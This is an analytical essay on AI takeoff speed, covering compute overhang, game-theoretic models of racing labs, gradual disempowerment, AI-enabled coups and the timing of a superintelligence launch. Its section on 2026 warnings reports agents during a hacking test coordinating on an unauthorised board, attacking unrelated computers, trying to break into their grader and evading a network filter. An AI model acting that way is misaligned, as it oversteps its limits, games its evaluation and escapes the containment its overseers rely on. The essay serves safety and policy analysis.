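AI could do part of the safety work, with each generation of systems helping researchers check the next. Wentworth expects this help to come too late, because an AI that could greatly speed up the hard parts of alignment research could do the same for AI research in general, so takeoff would begin around then. Others replied that AI might do half of both kinds of research before that point, and that a leading company could assign its AIs to safety. Some safety research may also need less computing power than building a stronger system.

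Recent experience fits the idea of a long middle period in which AIs are useful but can't yet replace anyone. Fortune (2026) reported in September that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were handling much of the troubleshooting at OpenAI. But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents between four and eight hours needed human help at least once, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, so the agents' help was speeding up AI development too. A slow takeoff gives safety an advantage here only if a large enough share of that help goes to safety work.

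### Short timelines with a slow takeoff

According to OpenAI's 2023 plan, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, many people at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", meaning a takeoff that starts soon and proceeds slowly. A slow takeoff that began later would give the same warnings and leave more years to prepare, and people who defend the claim usually agree that this would be better if anyone could arrange it. But they think a late start makes a slow takeoff less likely.

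The main reason is the overhang of unused computing power. Chips improve every year, so a developer who waits will have more computing power to use at once, and a ban on large training runs would leave even more unused. Suppose that better algorithms and more computing power contribute equally to progress. If developers stop work for six months while chip factories continue, they can make three months' worth of normal progress as soon as they resume. The pause gives people six extra months with present-day AI but takes away three months with slightly better AI. It does more harm than good only if those later months are more than twice as useful.

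An early start might also make it easier for developers to agree to slow down. In 2023 there were only a few leading companies, all Western, and most acknowledged the danger. Their work needed so many chips that it was easy to see who was doing it. More companies might join later, including less cautious ones in rival countries, and better algorithms could make large projects harder to spot.

The last step in the argument is that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it. Safety researchers could experiment on very capable systems instead of guessing what they would be like. Legislators usually respond to things that already exist, and people learn to live with a technology by using it. If all this is right, it could make sense to give up some time before takeoff to gain a smaller amount of time during it.

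Working faster to get a longer takeoff means giving up time before takeoff for time during it. If this brings takeoff forward by 24 months and makes it six months longer, each added month has to be worth more than four of the months given up. The 24 months would certainly be lost, and the six might never come. A company can bring AGI forward by spending more and working harder, but the length of takeoff depends largely on the technology, so nobody can just choose a slow one. If AI turns out to be able to improve itself in three days, starting early will have wasted time that people needed.

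One defender of acceleration answered this by considering two equally likely worlds. In the first, the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, so acceleration cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1 percent to zero. In the second, overhang matters a lot and alignment is only tricky, so acceleration raises the chance of survival from 5 percent to 50 percent. The average chance is 25 percent with acceleration and 3 percent without it. Nearly all the difference comes from the assumed jump from 5 to 50 percent, for which the defender gave no evidence. If acceleration raised the chance in the second world from 5 percent to only 6 percent, the averages would be the same.

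The overhang argument also assumes that chips will keep accumulating. Making advanced chips depends on a fragile chain of suppliers in several countries, so governments that wanted to slow AI might also be able to slow chip production, which would leave a smaller overhang after a pause.

It is also unclear whether a company that promises to be careful later will keep its promise. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared OpenAI's plan to a hypothetical statement in which ExxonMobil promised to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. OpenAI wrote that developers would probably need to coordinate and slow down "at critical junctures", but did not explain how anyone would recognise one.

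### Warnings and responses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to the summary of the findings in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed, and tried to break into the program grading them.

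This was the kind of warning that the case for slow takeoff relies on. The agents were too weak to do lasting harm, but the same fault would be far more dangerous in a stronger system. However, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, seven days after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. An attack on another company's computers is also hard to miss, so the episode does not show whether people would notice a fault that looked like good behaviour.

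OpenAI then slowed down. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 3 September it began to release its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in another training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a successor model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The warnings repeatedly led the company to delay its work, but the measures it took in August did not prevent another escape in September.

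In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had begun to help build its successors, which had made progress much faster since the summer. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He warned that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults as those in the attack could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

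The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that the co-founder thought even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment. They would also use it to run their operations more carefully, study what happens inside models and test them for longer. He did not ask for a halt, but proposed that companies let outside evaluators work permanently on their premises, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreements with China.

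Amodei's case depends heavily on some years being more valuable than others. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause came too early, because the models of that time could not deceive anyone or pursue a plan of their own. Studying them to learn about alignment, he wrote, was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes this as a real change of position. Current models, by contrast, seem to Amodei an almost inexhaustible source of insight into what can go wrong. This supports OpenAI's old claim that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, but it is not a reason to rush now that the more valuable time may have arrived.

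One or two extra years would also be a large change. They would lengthen the AI Futures Project's example takeoff from 18 months to between two and a half and three and a half years. By the reasoning in the table above, that would help a great deal if important faults typically take a year to find, as Amodei seems to expect. Wentworth's view implies that developers would spend most of the extra time re-examining faults they had already found.

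Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he agreed with Amodei about the need "to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators. OpenAI had already said publicly that it no longer expected AGI to arrive as a sudden breakthrough. The Decoder reported that the company now saw AGI as a continuous process and had therefore adopted a more practical approach to safety. OpenAI also says that people still decide whether to scale up, pause or release its systems. It has therefore kept the part of its 2023 plan that favoured a slow takeoff. Short timelines are harder to reconcile with its new position, unless OpenAI has already reached the critical point at which it meant to slow down.

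Governments responded less strongly than the companies. Within three days of Amodei's essay, President Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026) recounts that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Both governments then did more than these reactions suggested. On 25 September, Axios reported, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue about superintelligence. Four days later, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is not enforceable in court, and the Associated Press described it as a way for the companies to police themselves.

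The accord came 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, which is about a seventh of an 18-month takeoff. That is quick for a government, but the accord was only a voluntary promise. Rivalry between companies and between countries makes binding limits difficult, and it is also one reason a slower takeoff could be dangerous.

By the end of 2026 the main proposals had not been adopted. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily in the meantime. Amodei argued that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and so is not a fixed probability. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), agreed that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he called even the standards Anthropic holds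 up as an example to other companies "woefully inadequate", and objected that the company is racing towards superintelligence while trying to set that example.

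## How a slower takeoff could add danger

Anthropic can call for a slower pace while still racing because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. A slow takeoff could make this problem worse. The first developer to finish in a three-day takeoff probably has no competition, but over ten years other companies have time to copy the leader's methods and build their own systems, and somebody has to persuade each of them to be careful.

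Suppose that making an AI safe adds 10 percent to its cost. The heads of two or three small laboratories might agree to pay. But a slow takeoff gives companies years to sell products before the most dangerous systems arrive, and by then they may be among the largest firms in the world, with shareholders who resent the extra expense. On the other hand, they would have reputations to protect, and small accidents along the way would give them reasons to pay. Much depends on the price, since most companies would probably accept an extra 1 percent, but hardly any would accept a hundred times as much computing and three more years of testing.

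### A model of racing laboratories

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models this kind of competition among three labs. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable, and keeps that share fixed throughout the takeoff. Another 5 percent goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. A lab that uses more for capability finishes sooner but adds to the danger, because safety researchers have had less time to learn. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, each lab keeps its business and one also wins a prize worth as much as the three businesses combined. A lab that finishes a year before two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three finish together.

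Taking one month longer costs a lab 0.25 percent of what it expects to gain, because later money is worth less, and another 2.5 percent because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. In return the danger falls, but only by a third as much as if all three labs had waited. Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly risks of catastrophe over the whole takeoff. A lab will wait only if a month's delay by everyone would lower this sum by at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3, percentage points. In general, the reduction it needs is:

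*Nr + κ(N − 1)π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly the odds of winning depend on being early, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. If one rule bound all the labs, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough to make the month worthwhile, because one of them wins the prize whatever the pace.

| Case | Computing spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
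|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs, being early matters half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three labs under the best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs under the best common rule that adds at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

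The top row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project's worked example, assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing on capability, and set *κ* to produce that split. The model is therefore not evidence that AI companies are running a 75 percent risk. It is more useful for showing how risk changes when the number of labs or the rules change. When Gan started from a 25 percent risk instead, the best common rule reduced it to 3.8 percent.

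Devoting only 0.06 percent of computing power to capability still allows progress, because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months it has grown nearly 3,000-fold, so 0.06 percent of it is more than three times what a racing lab used for capability at the start. If governments also slowed chip production, the takeoff would last even longer.

The common rule helps because safety researchers keep learning at a steady rate. In the model, a year of their work cuts the danger at every later level of ability by almost two-thirds. Wentworth, who thinks people find most problems quickly or never, would expect a year of work to reduce the danger much less. If safety researchers learned nothing, delay would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, and even labs under a common rule would choose not to slow down.

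Gan also examined what would happen if one careful lab alone slowed to the pace of the best common rule. Its two rivals would reduce their spending on capability from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the improvement from binding every lab to the rule. It is still a large benefit from one company's decision, though that company would be much less likely to win the prize.

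The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed. If it led every lab to raise the share of its computing used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would respond by using 75 percent for capability, and the risk would fall only to 53.6 percent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

In the model, publishing everything would work as well as a common rule. If every lab released its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. Real companies would probably publish late and keep some work secret, which would bring back part of the race. Gan also leaves out foreign competitors, who could use the published findings too.

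### Many competitors or one winner

Greater danger makes labs more willing to wait in Gan's model, but not in the race described in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Everyone suffers the catastrophe regardless of who causes it, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares releasing an AI with waiting, and only the prize affects the choice. Under some conditions, which the paper calls the "suicide region", rational developers go ahead even though they expect to lose by it. Greater danger widens this range of conditions. Developers could escape it by agreeing in advance to share enough of the prize.

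This result requires the winner to take nearly everything, which is less likely if takeoff is slow and several companies sell similar systems. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) considers the opposite case, in which a single AI ends up controlling the world. In that case there is only one chance to align it, and a careful team that finishes second achieves nothing. Safety and speed then conflict sharply, so developers who expect a fast takeoff may race the hardest before it begins.

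A slow takeoff could therefore bring in more competitors while making it less important to be first. By Gan's formula, if being early mattered half as much, even five labs would race less hard than the three in the main example. The five would wait if doing so reduced the danger by 6.9 points, while the three would require 8.3. Gan's settings are illustrative, so they cannot show which effect would be larger in practice.

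The formula also implies that a single lab, with no rivals to race, would go as slowly as labs under a common rule. But without rivals, there might be no check on its power. *AGI and World Government*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes an intelligence explosion in which the first project to build AGI decides what happens to the world next, including whether to share its power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why even established democracies might not be safe. A leader who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI systems loyal only to that leader could replace them. The head of an AI project could also build systems secretly loyal to him.

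An army might take ten years to replace its soldiers, so a coup of this kind could also happen in a slow takeoff. But rivals and the public would have more time to notice, and other developers would have systems of similar strength. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but calls this conclusion very uncertain. *AI Centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that several projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

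Gan's model counts only catastrophes from AI, so it leaves out the main argument against having one lab, which is that the lab might seize power. Suppose a seizure of power would be as bad as a catastrophe, and having three labs would rule it out. On the model's main numbers, one lab would then be worse than three racing labs only if it seized power in more than 73 percent of the cases in which it avoided catastrophe. If racing carried a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, the threshold would be 22 percent. People who disagree about centralization may therefore disagree mostly about how dangerous the AI is. Several labs under a binding common rule would avoid the choice between racing and centralization, if anyone could enforce the rule.

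### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, described how people could lose control of their future without any person or AI setting out to take it from them:

1. AI does more and more jobs better and more cheaply than people. Employers that keep human staff lose business to those that don't, so people lose their wages and their part in economic decisions.
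2. Governments no longer need their citizens' work and have less reason to look after them. Politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and carry them out.
3. AI produces most of what people read and watch. In the past, ideas that stopped people from working tended to die out with the societies that adopted them. Such ideas can spread more easily once a society doesn't depend on human work.
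4. These changes reinforce one another. For example, voters who have come to believe that AI makes better decisions elect governments that hand over more of them.
5. Institutions eventually stop serving people, who no longer have enough money or political power to change them back.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that all humans would gradually lose power. He points out that some people would still own shares and companies after wages disappeared. Their AIs could invest for them, and governments could tax any income that AIs earned. This would leave a few people with enormous power. Davidson finds it hard to see how the dozens of people who run the leading countries and AI companies would lose control if honest AI advisers told them where events were heading. He guesses that, if alignment is solved, all humans losing control is a tenth as likely as either extreme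 concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Jan Kulveit answered in *Also very rough response* that the people formally in charge may have little real power. Britain's tax authority collects money in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. An AI that served a government could similarly bypass its leaders. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their power through open conflict, since Charles I lost a war with Parliament and was executed. The monarchy is therefore a poor example of a gradual process, but it still shows that someone can keep an office after losing its power.

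One of Kulveit's co-authors added that owning property is riskier for people who can't work. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments may starve if they lose them. Another reply to Davidson suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years before their AIs took over. If some leaders accepted, the rest might have to do the same to keep up.

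They also disagreed about culture. Davidson expects people to keep deciding what gets made because they will be the ones paying for it. Kulveit thinks this is backwards, because culture shapes what people want to pay for. His example is anonymous accounts in India and Pakistan that influence right-wing Americans on Twitter, including Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than the people running the accounts. Davidson replied that humans would own the AIs that produced the culture. They would, but a company that earns money from attention may let its AIs produce whatever holds attention best.

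Davidson also thinks that a slow takeoff, though it creates the danger of gradual disempowerment, would give people time to deal with it as it emerged. They would understand the problem much better than they do now, and millions of AIs, thinking more than 100 times faster than people, could spend years improving alignment.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related criticism from sociology, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, but new technologies have often provoked conflict, and people have sometimes changed the course of those technologies. He also warns that the expectation of superintelligence might itself cause a sudden upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before any such AI exists.

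Opposition seems likely when people lose their jobs, because they will notice and know whom to blame, but less likely when a government listens to its citizens slightly less each year. People responded quickly when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but that was a single event with an obvious victim.

Davidson's strongest version of the scenario has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for particular customers. People come to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the danger. Anyone who refuses to use such systems falls behind, so careful people can see what is happening but have less and less power to stop it. Most of the harm in this version comes from competition, and fewer developers or a common rule would weaken that competition.

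### When a fast takeoff might be gentler

Davidson says that giving an aligned AI control could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Gopal Sarma (2017) used a similar idea in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He argued that if the first systems had the right values and kept them as they improved, a hard takeoff, lasting minutes to days, would disrupt the world less than a soft one, which might last many months or years. Takeoff speed is how quickly the AI becomes more intelligent, and the AI could then change the world as slowly as it liked, although the phrase "intelligence explosion" makes people imagine violent change during a hard takeoff. A more intelligent AI would also act with more knowledge and skill.

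For example, a well-meaning AI of roughly human ability might reorganise a country's hospitals and make thousands of mistakes. In a soft takeoff, people could face years of such attempts. In a hard takeoff, the same AI would soon be able to foresee most of the mistakes. But a well-designed AI of modest ability should detect that the task is beyond it and leave the hospitals alone until it can do better. This would make a soft takeoff less disruptive than Sarma suggests, unless competitors pushed their AIs into jobs they could not yet do well.

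The argument depends on the first systems having the right design, as Sarma says himself. He also says that a soft takeoff may give people a chance to intervene if the design is flawed. Whether speed is better therefore depends on how likely the design is to be right. If *p* is that probability, *D* is the extra harm from the disruption of a soft takeoff, *L* is the harm done by a flawed superintelligence, and *c* is the chance that people would catch and correct a fatal flaw in a soft takeoff but not in a hard one, then a hard takeoff is better only if:

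*pD > (1 − p)cL*

Suppose that a flawed superintelligence would do 100 units of harm and the extra disruption would do 5. If a soft takeoff gave people a 20 percent chance (*c*) of correcting a fatal flaw, developers would have to be more than 80 percent sure of their design before a hard takeoff was better. If the disruption did only 1 unit, they would need to be more than 95 percent sure. A flawed superintelligence might kill everyone, so even these thresholds are probably too low. Wentworth's doubts about trial and error lower *c* and so support Sarma's case, but they also make it harder to be confident in the design.

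### Slowness or too many developers

Racing comes mainly from having several developers and no common rule. Gan varied how long the takeoff would last if labs used half their computing for capability, while keeping the reward for being early fixed. The labs chose to devote 95 percent of their computing to capability when that length was nine months, 50 percent when it was 18 months, and 33 percent when it was 36 months. The chance of catastrophe was 77 percent in the nine-month case and 66 percent in the 36-month case. A slow takeoff makes racing worse only if it brings in enough new competitors to outweigh the effect of the extra time. If the slow takeoff resulted from a binding rule, that rule would remove most of the reason to race.

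Gradual disempowerment depends on both time and competition. A three-day takeoff would be over before employers and governments had changed much, although the same process could begin afterwards. Competition keeps people from stopping the process once they notice it, at least in Davidson's strongest version.

Slowness itself causes the disruption that worries Sarma, and it prolongs exposure to any dangerous systems that already exist. Even with a single careful developer, the world could rely for years on AI that was powerful enough to change it but still lacked the wisdom to do so well.

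## When delay lowers the total risk

Whether a slower takeoff is safer depends partly on which kind of danger AI poses. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished *state risk*, which builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from *step risk*, which comes from making a transition, however long it takes. A deployed AI that might turn against its developers is a state risk, because every extra month gives it more chances to do so. Training a stronger AI whose properties nobody knows yet is a step risk.

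Gan compares a takeoff to climbing a mountain. Each day near the summit is dangerous because of the cold and thin air, so a slow climber faces more of this danger. Her risk of falling depends on how far she climbs, not on how many days she takes. Going slowly helps only if her body uses the time to adjust to the altitude. The AI equivalent of adjusting is safety research.

### A formula for the danger

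Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which shares its basic model with his work on racing labs, puts both kinds of risk into one formula. The *hazard* is the monthly rate at which an irreversible loss of human control would occur, given that it has not happened yet:

*hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of advance] × e^(−S)*

- *F* is the capability of the most advanced AI. It runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
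- *h(F)* is the state risk, the hazard per month of having an AI of capability *F*.
- *k(F)* is the step risk, the hazard per unit of capability gained. Multiplying it by the speed of advance, in units of capability per month, turns it into a monthly hazard.
- *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, measured by how much protection it gives. Each addition of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the hazard from every later system.

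The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the monthly hazards over a takeoff, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an *H* of 0.12 and an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.

If a lab advances at half the speed, the step risk per month halves but there are twice as many months, so the total step risk stays the same. The total state risk doubles.

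### Doubling the length of a takeoff

In Gan's scenario, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, or an *H* of 1.39 (the logarithm of 4). State risk and step risk each contribute half. Suppose a lab spends twice as long at every level of capability, so that takeoff lasts 36 months, but learns nothing extra about safety. State risk rises from 0.69 to 1.39, while step risk stays at 0.69. *H* therefore rises to 2.08 (the logarithm of 8), and the chance of catastrophe rises to 87.5 percent.

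To cancel this rise, safety knowledge has to cut the hazard by a third at every level of capability. That takes an extra 0.41 units of *S* (the logarithm of 1.5). In the scenario, a month of safety research on the usual scale adds 0.086 units, so the lab needs about 4.7 months of research. It would have to do this before the takeoff got going, so that it had the knowledge at every level. Waiting that long at the start would add less than 0.01 to *H*, because the first system is not very dangerous.

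| Takeoff | State risk | Step risk | Total (*H*) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 75% |
| 36 months, no extra safety knowledge | 1.39 | 0.69 | 2.08 | 87.5% |
| 36 months, 0.41 extra units at every level | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.39 | 75% |
| 36 months, safety research continues at its usual monthly rate | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 43% |

The figures follow from Gan's formula and settings, though he does not work through this example. The last row is the most realistic version of the stretched takeoff, since safety researchers would presumably keep working. The lab takes twice as long to reach each level of capability and has done twice as much safety research by then. The extra knowledge passes 0.41 units after about nine months and reaches 1.55 by the end, when most of the danger comes.

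The benefit depends on how productive safety research is. In the scenario, each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. If it removed only about 2.6 percent, and the risk at full speed was still 75 percent, doubling the length of the takeoff would not change the total risk. If research were less productive than that, the slower takeoff would be more dangerous.

### Where the numbers come from

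The 18 months and the 75 percent again come from the AI Futures Project, but Gan assumed the even split between state and step risk. He also assumed that three quarters of the danger comes in the upper half of the capability range, which a lab at full speed crosses in the last three months. The model excludes any danger after the takeoff ends.

The figure of 8.3 percent is also based on a judgement. The AI Futures Project guessed that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treated this policy as a one-year pause at the start of takeoff, with safety research continuing at its usual rate, and worked out how productive the research must be to achieve that drop. A year of research would have to reduce the later hazard from 1.39 to 0.49, because the wait adds 0.02 and the total of 0.51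 corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

The model can't show that delay works, because nobody has measured the productivity of safety research and Gan chose a value to match a guess that delay would work well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calls these inputs a scenario and labels each one as assumed, fitted or taken from the AI Futures Project.

The knowledge needed to cancel the risk added by a slower takeoff depends only on how much of the danger is state risk, not on the starting risk. Many people would put the starting risk far below 75 percent. Gan cites a 25 percent estimate of AI takeover by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. With a starting risk of 10 percent, stretching the takeoff without learning anything would raise the risk to 14.6 percent, but cancelling the rise would still take 0.41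 units of knowledge. If all of the danger were state risk, the lab would need 0.69 units, or about eight months of research. If none of it were, the lab would need no extra knowledge, and anything it learned would lower the total risk.

### Doing the safety research first

Gan also considers two promises a regulator might make without knowing how productive safety research is. One is to cap the hazard at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The other is to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months, because a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped.

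His proposed policy is to do safety research first and then follow the usual development path. In the most cautious version, the lab uses all its computing power for safety research for a year. It then makes AI more capable on the same 18-month schedule it would have followed at full speed. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the lab needs only 12.5 percent of it to keep this schedule, instead of 50 percent. The rest goes to safety research until the takeoff ends, and customers get nothing for 30 months.

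If safety research is too unproductive, no policy can keep both promises. Without safety knowledge, the state risk from the final system would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. If all the computing power went to safety research, at the productivity in Gan's scenario, each halving would take 2.9 months, or 17.2 months in total. The regulator has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as in the scenario, even 30 months would be too short. Doing the research first keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the scenario's figure. Gan leaves open whether another policy could work between 57 and 69 percent.

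At 69 percent, the lowest productivity for which the guarantee holds, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years, and all of the value over the first two. Gan compares the 8 percent with the scenario's 75 percent risk at full speed. This comparison understates the benefit, because going at full speed would also be more dangerous if safety research were that unproductive. He estimates that the full-speed risk would be 93.5 percent at half the scenario's productivity.

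Better evidence would reduce the service value lost to the guarantee. A regulator who was sure that safety research was at least as productive as in the scenario could require only 7.5 months of it at the start and let the lab serve customers afterwards. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of the five-year service value, and the risk would still be about 8 percent. The cautious policy would leave a 2 percent risk at that productivity, but customers would lose much more under it if the usual takeoff were longer. If takeoff took 36 months at full speed, they would go without the service for four years and lose 43 percent of the five-year value.

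These results assume that what researchers learn from weaker AI still protects people from stronger AI. If half of that knowledge became useless during the takeoff, the guarantee would require safety research to be 7 percent *more* productive than in the scenario. Wentworth has doubts about learning from weak systems, so he would probably expect a large loss of this kind.

A ceiling on the monthly hazard can also increase the total risk. Gan simulated a lab that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling. When safety research was a quarter as productive as in the scenario, the lab fell 52 months behind schedule, and the chance of catastrophe rose by 20 percentage points because the lower monthly hazard lasted for many more months.

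### Which month of delay is worth most

In Gan's model, a short pause reduces the total risk if the knowledge gained protects people from more hazard than the pause adds. Per month of pause, the reduction in *H* is:

*m × A − w*

*m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the hazard still to come, and *w* is the monthly state risk from the AI that already exists. At the start of the scenario, the value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It falls as the takeoff proceeds and becomes negative just before month 16, when the existing AI is very dangerous and little of the hazard is still to come.

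The best time for a one-year pause is therefore at the beginning, if safety research is equally productive throughout. If the lab used its capability computing for safety during that year and then followed the usual path, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 15 percent. Gan tested two reasons for waiting: safety research might become three times as productive as AI improved, or half of what researchers learned early might later become useless. The first alone did not change the best starting date, and the second alone moved it by only two months. With both, the best time to start was after about nine months, but waiting that long lowered the chance of catastrophe only from 30 percent to 27 percent.

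A pause can help a little even if safety research achieves nothing, because the overhang of computing power lets the lab move through the later, more dangerous capability levels faster when it resumes. In the scenario, a year-long pause of this kind lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points if it comes at the start, but raises it if it begins after month 12.8. The overhang lowers the risk here only because Gan assumes that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. If fast gains are more dangerous, the faster progress after a pause could cancel the benefit.

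### Pausing just before launch

Bostrom (2026) concludes almost the opposite in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In many of the cases he considers, it is best to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it.

He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a risky operation. The operation might kill her, but she could also die while waiting for a better surgeon. In his model, the operation is the launch of superintelligence, and the state risk is mostly ordinary death from disease and old age. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that superintelligent medicine would extend this to 1,400. Under these assumptions, launching immediately would give them a higher life expectancy than never launching, provided the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 percent.

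This doesn't mean that they should accept a 97 percent risk if waiting would reduce it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) gives a rule for how long to wait. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk.

Suppose a launch today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and safety research reduces this risk by a tenth every year. Waiting another year raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 55 percent, a relative improvement of 10 percent. If people have 40 years left to live on average, their risk of dying during that year is about 2.5 percent, so waiting is worthwhile. After about nine years, the risk from a launch is down to 20 percent, and waiting another year would raise the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 82 percent. That relative improvement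 is also 2.5 percent, so it is time to launch.

Whether delay lowers the total risk depends heavily on whose deaths count. Bostrom counts only people alive now. Someone concerned with the survival of humanity would not count ordinary deaths as background risk, because new generations replace the old. If the only background risk were a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction, the same rule would mean waiting nearly 40 years, until the risk from a launch had fallen to about 1 percent. Binder was surprised by how easily humanity could rationally accept even a risk of a few percent, and noted that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. Bostrom had also planned to analyse timing in terms of humanity's survival, but according to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he left this for future work that "might never get done".

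Even for people alive today, the best delay could be decades if medicine improved first. In Bostrom's example, they become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years, without help from AGI. Waiting 50 years to launch AGI might then make sense, because most of them could expect to live that long. Fifty years would also be long enough for children born through embryo selection to grow up and work on AI safety.

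Bostrom's advice to pause just before launch comes from his assumptions about when safety research is most productive. He expects moderate progress before AGI exists, because researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have the real system, he expects very fast progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, moderate progress again for several years, and eventually very slow progress. Under these assumptions, most of the benefit comes early in the pause, so the best length is often some months or a few years. In some cases it is worth reaching AGI sooner to start this productive period earlier. OpenAI used to make a similar argument for short timelines, but Bostrom's version requires developers to pause once they reach AGI.

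Bostrom and Gan also differ on when the danger occurs. In Bostrom's model, the AI poses no danger until somebody launches it, so keeping a finished system in the laboratory adds little harm beyond the ordinary deaths that occur meanwhile. In Gan's model, the finished system is the most dangerous one to keep, and a one-month pause at the very end of his full-speed takeoff would carry a more than 40 percent chance of catastrophe. Bostrom's advice is therefore reasonable only if developers can safely contain the system while they study it. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that they can't take containment for granted. Bostrom does consider a world that becomes more dangerous around the time AGI arrives, and finds that a doubling of the death rate would modestly shorten the best pause.

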